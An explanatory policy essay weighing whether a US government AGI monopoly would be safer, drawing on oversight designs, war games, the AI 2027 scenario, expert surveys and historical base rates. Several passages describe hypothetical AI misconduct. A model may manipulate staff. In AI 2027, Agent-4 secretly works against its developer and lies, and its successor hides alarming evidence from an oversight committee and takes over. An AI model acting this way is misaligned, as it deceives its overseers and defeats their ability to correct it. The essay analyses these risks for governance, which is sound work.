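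When a member of the technical staff called an emergency pause, a designated official would carry out the order at once. The project would keep that official away from the model in case the model had learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and ultimately from the board. She compared this to the cord that any worker at a Toyota factory can pull to stop the production line. An insider could call pauses to sabotage the project, but each false alarm would delay work by only an hour. A more likely problem is that a junior engineer would hesitate to stop a project that the president had called vital.

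The dissent channel is for slower disagreements. Hastings-Woodhouse borrowed it from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews a technical objection. In the AI project, objectors could stay anonymous by having a surrogate present the case, and they could appeal. The panel would have to resolve the disagreement instead of just recording it. Legal protection for people who use such channels is uncertain. Contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger" have some protection, but that test is hard to meet for an engineer who has only ambiguous signs that a model is hiding its goals. Hastings-Woodhouse suggested protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

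Internal audit would check whether the project followed its own procedures and whether those procedures worked. Ordinary government auditors lack the expertise for this, so Hastings-Woodhouse proposed a special inspector general like the one Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan. The Afghanistan inspector published years of reports that contradicted optimistic official accounts. But in 2017 the American command in Kabul classified figures on Afghan troop numbers and casualties that earlier reports had included, so the inspector could no longer publish them.

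The verification programme could also preserve some work for independent groups. Hastings-Woodhouse would put it outside the secret core of the project, perhaps at a national laboratory, with looser clearance requirements and foreign partners. Independent groups could help design methods for detecting secret training runs without seeing the project's models.

### Can inside checks replace outside ones?

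Inside checks are faster and deeper than outside ones. An engineer watching a training run can stop it in minutes, while METR needed 11 weeks to study one question at one company. A board with binding authority could also enforce its decisions, which no independent safety organisation can do. METR can publish a warning but cannot make Anthropic act on it. Hastings-Woodhouse noted that a single project could apply one set of pause rules without worrying that a domestic rival had looser ones. If Congress adopted all seven features and the president respected them, a state project might well be under stronger control than any AI company today.

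Everyone involved would ultimately depend on the same government. In January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. In June he dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A president who believed the board was making the US lose the AI race to China could try to replace its members too, and if the dispute was classified, voters might never hear of it.

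Outside checks are useful even if they are weaker than inside ones, provided they fail for different reasons. Suppose an inside audit misses 30% of serious flaws and an outside evaluator misses 40%. If their failures are independent, both miss only 12%. If the outsiders see only what the auditors choose to show them, they may overlook the same flaws, and the combined figure could be as high as 30%. Turning METR into a contractor that reports to the project's managers would move the combined figure towards 30%, however good METR's staff were.

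Inside checks therefore cannot fully replace outside ones, particularly when the project's leaders are the source of the pressure. S. 2938, the U.S. Senate bill that mentions nationalization, offers a compromise. Its testing programme would have to arrange "classified, independent third-party assessments" as far as feasible, along with blind evaluations of models. The developer would receive a formal report, and Congress would get a yearly update on the programme's findings and recommendations, giving it an independent source of information even if the public had none.

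The bill does not specify who would choose the third parties, or whether they could speak directly to Congress. It also might not cover a government project. Its duties apply to a "person" that develops advanced AI for use in interstate or foreign commerce, and courts normally presume that "person" in a federal law does not include the federal government.

Private companies can also shut evaluators out, which is a good reply to all these worries. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers published, and that both companies choose who reviews them. Evaluators have access in 2026 because a few executives decided to give it, and a new chief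 executive or unhappy shareholders could end it. A state could make access compulsory. Under S. 2938, developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, or pay at least $1 million a day. For a trillion-dollar company, that minimum is only about 0.04% of its value a year, but a developer that refused would also be forbidden to release its models.

This is a strong argument for compulsory access, but a government can impose that on private companies without taking them over. Doing so may even be easier than imposing it on a state project, because the findings would embarrass the companies and not the officials who ordered the evaluations. If the state ran the project, the president could grant or withdraw METR's access in an afternoon.

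A law creating a monopoly could protect the independence of outside evaluators. Congress could let a body such as the National Academy of Sciences choose the evaluators, pay them from a fund that the project did not control, and give them the right to brief members of Congress and publish an unclassified conclusion. METR's assessment of Anthropic shows that a conclusion can be public while most of the evidence stays secret. The present administration would probably resist these provisions. Semafor reported that prominent organisations on the left and right have asked it to publish its framework for testing private models, and it has not done so.

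## War games, scenarios and surveys

Researchers have also tried to foresee how a state project would behave by running war games, writing scenarios and surveying experts and the public. In a war game, people play governments and companies, and the results show how those players respond to the goals and rules the designers set. A scenario is a detailed story about the future. Writing one forces researchers to decide who does what and when, which exposes gaps in their reasoning, but a story can be consistent and still unlikely. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, by the European think tank CFG, offers its scenarios as thought-provoking starting points for policy planning as well as plausible futures. Surveys record what people believe and, like war games and scenarios, don't measure the risk from unaligned AI.

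### Intelligence Rising

In the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, two teams play states and two play technology companies. All four try to develop AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Each turn covers two years. The teams choose policies and divide their research effort, and they can keep either secret. If a team deploys the most advanced AI, a dice roll usually determines whether it is safe.

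*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 game sessions held between September 2020 and July 2024. Five took place at effective altruism conferences, where many people already worry about AI. The rest were for existing groups, including four at AI companies, seven at think tanks or non-profits and seven on university courses. At least 39 sessions included people working in, or training for, AI development or governance.

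In "a large minority" of games, the race became a direct contest between states, which often required them to nationalize companies. But the paper uses "nationalisation" for public-private partnerships as well as full takeovers, so this does not show how often a government monopoly arose. Chinese teams found full takeovers easier than American teams did. American teams usually formed partnerships late in the game, and the companies often kept the final decision on deployment while the state protected them. Part of this difference arose because the facilitators made American takeovers pass extra checks, which represented lawsuits or opposition in Congress.

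Company teams spent much time persuading governments that safety mattered, then cut corners on safety as the race ended. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to delay. No team ever delayed because of imminent safety concerns, although many players knew the risks. This is discouraging for state projects as well as companies. However, players on the last turn have nothing left to protect, and nobody actually dies from a bad dice roll, so they may gamble more than real leaders would. Some teams did pause earlier, which often led to better outcomes, though the facilitators thought such caution might be less realistic.

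Gruetzemacher and colleagues concluded that nationalization was the most effective solution to the coordination problem, especially when combined with international agreements. They also found that players portrayed companies as less responsible than either government, particularly near the end of the game. These findings are the most favourable evidence for a monopoly from any of these games, but they are partly a result of the rules. When several teams deploy, each rolls separately for safety, and one failure is enough to cause a bad ending. The idea that every extra developer adds another chance of disaster is therefore built into the game, so the results are not independent evidence for it.

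Nationalization did not lead the rival states to cooperate either. Few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the AI jointly, and teams often broke the agreements they made. In quite a few games, the bloc that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its AI. Theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events across all the games.

The three facilitators designed the game, judged the players' moves and co-wrote the paper. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Most players were young, educated and from Europe or North America, so their portrayal of the Chinese government as careful about alignment is better evidence of what Western players expect of China than of how China would act. The facilitators still recommended that governments study nationalization early to avoid having to improvise it in a crisis.

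### Officials in a crisis

RAND, an American research organization, has run a newer series of games in which players act as the president's senior national security advisers. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. The players first learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had reached what it regarded as AGI and asked for direct government support.

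Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder China's progress or speed up America's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. All the players had the same job in the same crisis, so their recommendations depended heavily on what they already believed. If real officials behave the same way, a state project's caution would depend on whom the president appointed.

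The players who expected whoever reached AGI first to gain a lasting advantage also wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. In a state project, those procedures might include the safety checks. The players had trouble judging the company's claim to have reached AGI and wanted the government to be able to assess such claims quickly.

RAND has also run a game about AI that is already out of control. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), another *Infinite Potential* report, covers four runs in which players had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The game tests how a government copes after control is lost, so it doesn't show which kind of developer is more likely to lose it. The most recent report, by Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), is less relevant still, because its ten exercises, with 119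 participants, dealt with people misusing AI to create biological threats.

### The two endings of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), published by the AI Futures Project, is the best-known scenario about a government facing an unaligned AI. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In the story, an American company called OpenBrain is two months ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent. By September 2027, OpenBrain is using a model called Agent-4 for most of its research. Agent-4 is secretly working against the company, but the safety team has only circumstantial evidence of this.

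A whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the press, and the government responds by putting officials on a joint Oversight Committee with OpenBrain's leaders. The two endings diverge when the committee votes on whether to keep using Agent-4.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls development | OpenBrain, managed jointly with officials | At first the same; later OpenBrain absorbs its main American rivals' projects, under executives and officials overseen by the president |
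| Oversight body | The joint Oversight Committee | The same committee, later enlarged to include the president and executives from the merged companies |
| Decisive vote | 6–4 to continue using Agent-4 | 6–4 to slow down and reassess |
| What happens next | Quick fixes remove the warning signs, and Agent-4 designs a successor that serves its own goals | Outside researchers help expose Agent-4's lies, and OpenBrain shuts it down |
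| Outcome | AI takes over and kills nearly everyone | People keep control, but a very small group holds enormous power |

The form of ownership is the same in both endings when the committee votes, and two members switching sides would change the result. The scenario therefore does not suggest that government control is enough to prevent disaster. In the race ending, the committee gives officials a say, but it is also a small group that the AI can manipulate. Agent-5, the successor, learns what evidence would alarm the members and hides it from them.

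Something close to a monopoly appears only in the slowdown ending, a month after the vote. By then OpenBrain's lead over China is shrinking because it has replaced Agent-4 with a weaker but more transparent model. The president uses the Defense Production Act to effectively shut down the AGI projects of the five companies trailing OpenBrain and sell it most of their compute, raising its share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%. A monopoly could plausibly help in this way, by giving a project the compute to make up ground lost to a cautious decision, but someone has to make that decision first.

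China had already merged its best researchers into a state-backed effort led by DeepCent. In the slowdown ending, its leaders suspect that their AI is misaligned too, but they fear falling further behind, so they adopt a quick fix that fails. Thus, in the same story, one centralized project regains control of its AI and another does not.

Secrecy nearly prevents the good ending. Months before the leak, a security clearance requirement leads OpenBrain to sideline or dismiss people sympathetic to AI safety, partly for fear that they will become whistleblowers. The company later brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which increases its alignment expertise fivefold. If the project had been more tightly classified, the leak might not have happened and the outside researchers might not have been brought in.

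The race ending was the authors' best guess at what would happen. They wrote the slowdown ending afterwards, as the most likely way for people to stay in control from the same starting point, and said they did not recommend it as a plan. A later variant, *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), gives OpenBrain two American competitors only a month behind. That is closer to the real industry in 2026, and it leaves any one company much less time to stop and investigate.

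### Later dates and a different plan

*AI 2027* is named for the year its authors considered most likely for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later. In July 2025 they moved their median for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers about a year and a half later. They have since moved their estimates earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for a related milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

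According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), events were moving about 70–90% as fast as the scenario had predicted. In the scenario, the committee votes 30 months after the publication date of April 2025. If events continued at 70–90% of the predicted speed, a real government would face a similar choice some time in 2028. A state project that took two years to organise would be too late.

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published its own recommendations in *AI 2040*, which describes a world where the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Several companies in several countries would continue to develop AI slowly under a verified agreement, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The recommendations do not include combining this work into a single national project. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should be open about "everything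 but the model weights" so that outsiders could check their work.

According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, publishing training methods and alignment techniques would speed up safety research, expose dangerous practices and make the agreement easier to enforce. The plan would also let several companies reach similar capabilities, to stop any one project from building an overwhelming lead. It offers more time, the main safety benefit claimed for a monopoly, but through a speed limit that also covers China. The plan would fail if either government refused inspection, whereas a country can create a national monopoly without anyone else's consent.

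### What 272 experts expected

Expert surveys can show whether people who study AI consider racing a serious danger. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 risks, estimating severity only for those within their expertise.

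For each risk, they gave the probability of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030, first if governments and companies carried on as usual and then if they took practical, cost-effective precautions. The averages for the risks most relevant to a monopoly were:

| Risk | Business as usual | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
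| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

"Competitive dynamics" meant developers or states racing in ways that make them more likely to release unsafe systems. Because this definition includes races between states, the answers cannot show how much of the danger a national monopoly would remove. The 95% confidence interval for the first figure was 12.0–21.6%, which reflects uncertainty about the panel's average opinion, not about the world.

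The experts expected ordinary precautions to cut the danger from racing by more than half, which weakens the case for anything as drastic as a monopoly. They expected a smaller reduction in the danger from concentrated power, which a monopoly could make worse. They also assigned the most responsibility for addressing the risks to governments and general-purpose AI developers, but this is compatible with either regulation or state ownership.

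These percentages are probabilities of a catastrophe, not of human extinction specifically. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion, or comparable damage to institutions. Earlier forecasting tournaments used much stricter definitions and produced estimates of only 0.01–0.35% by 2030. Adding the percentages for the different risks would count some disasters several times, because the risks overlap. A race, for example, could produce a misaligned AI with dangerous capabilities.

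### Whom the public would trust

Polls ask whether AI development should slow down more often than they ask who should develop AI. In September 2026, a majority of American voters favoured a slowdown, but this does not imply that they supported nationalization, since regulation or a treaty could also slow development.

An older survey, by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, came closer to the question of ownership. In June 2018 they asked 2,000 American adults how much confidence they had in various organizations to develop AI in the public's best interests. About half had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers and in the US military, somewhat more than in technology companies. But people trusted technology companies more than the federal government to manage AI. Support for a state project might therefore depend on whether politicians presented it as a military programme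 or a government takeover. The survey predates ChatGPT by four years, and people who trust the military to build AI may still not want it to have a monopoly.

### How often Washington has taken control

History gives a rough idea of how likely the US government is to control the first AGI. *Will the US Government Control the First AGI?* counts a technology as government-controlled if the government could make at least half of the important decisions about developing and deploying it. By this standard, the US government controlled about 28% of important innovations between 1880 and 2023. The share was 35% during wars and the Cold War and 19% in peacetime. It was 38% for innovations that cost at least a billion dollars and 24% for cheaper ones. Adjusting for AGI's likely cost and for international tension gives an illustrative 30–31% chance that the government will control the first AGI.

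The sample was small, and one reader called the data "sketchy" and objected to how the study had applied the idea of government control. A historical average also leaves out unusual features of AI, such as private companies already having the researchers, the compute and the best models. The chance of a government monopoly should be lower than the chance of government control, because a government could direct the leading project and still allow others to compete with it. Even a reliable estimate of how likely a government takeover is would not show whether it would make AI safer.
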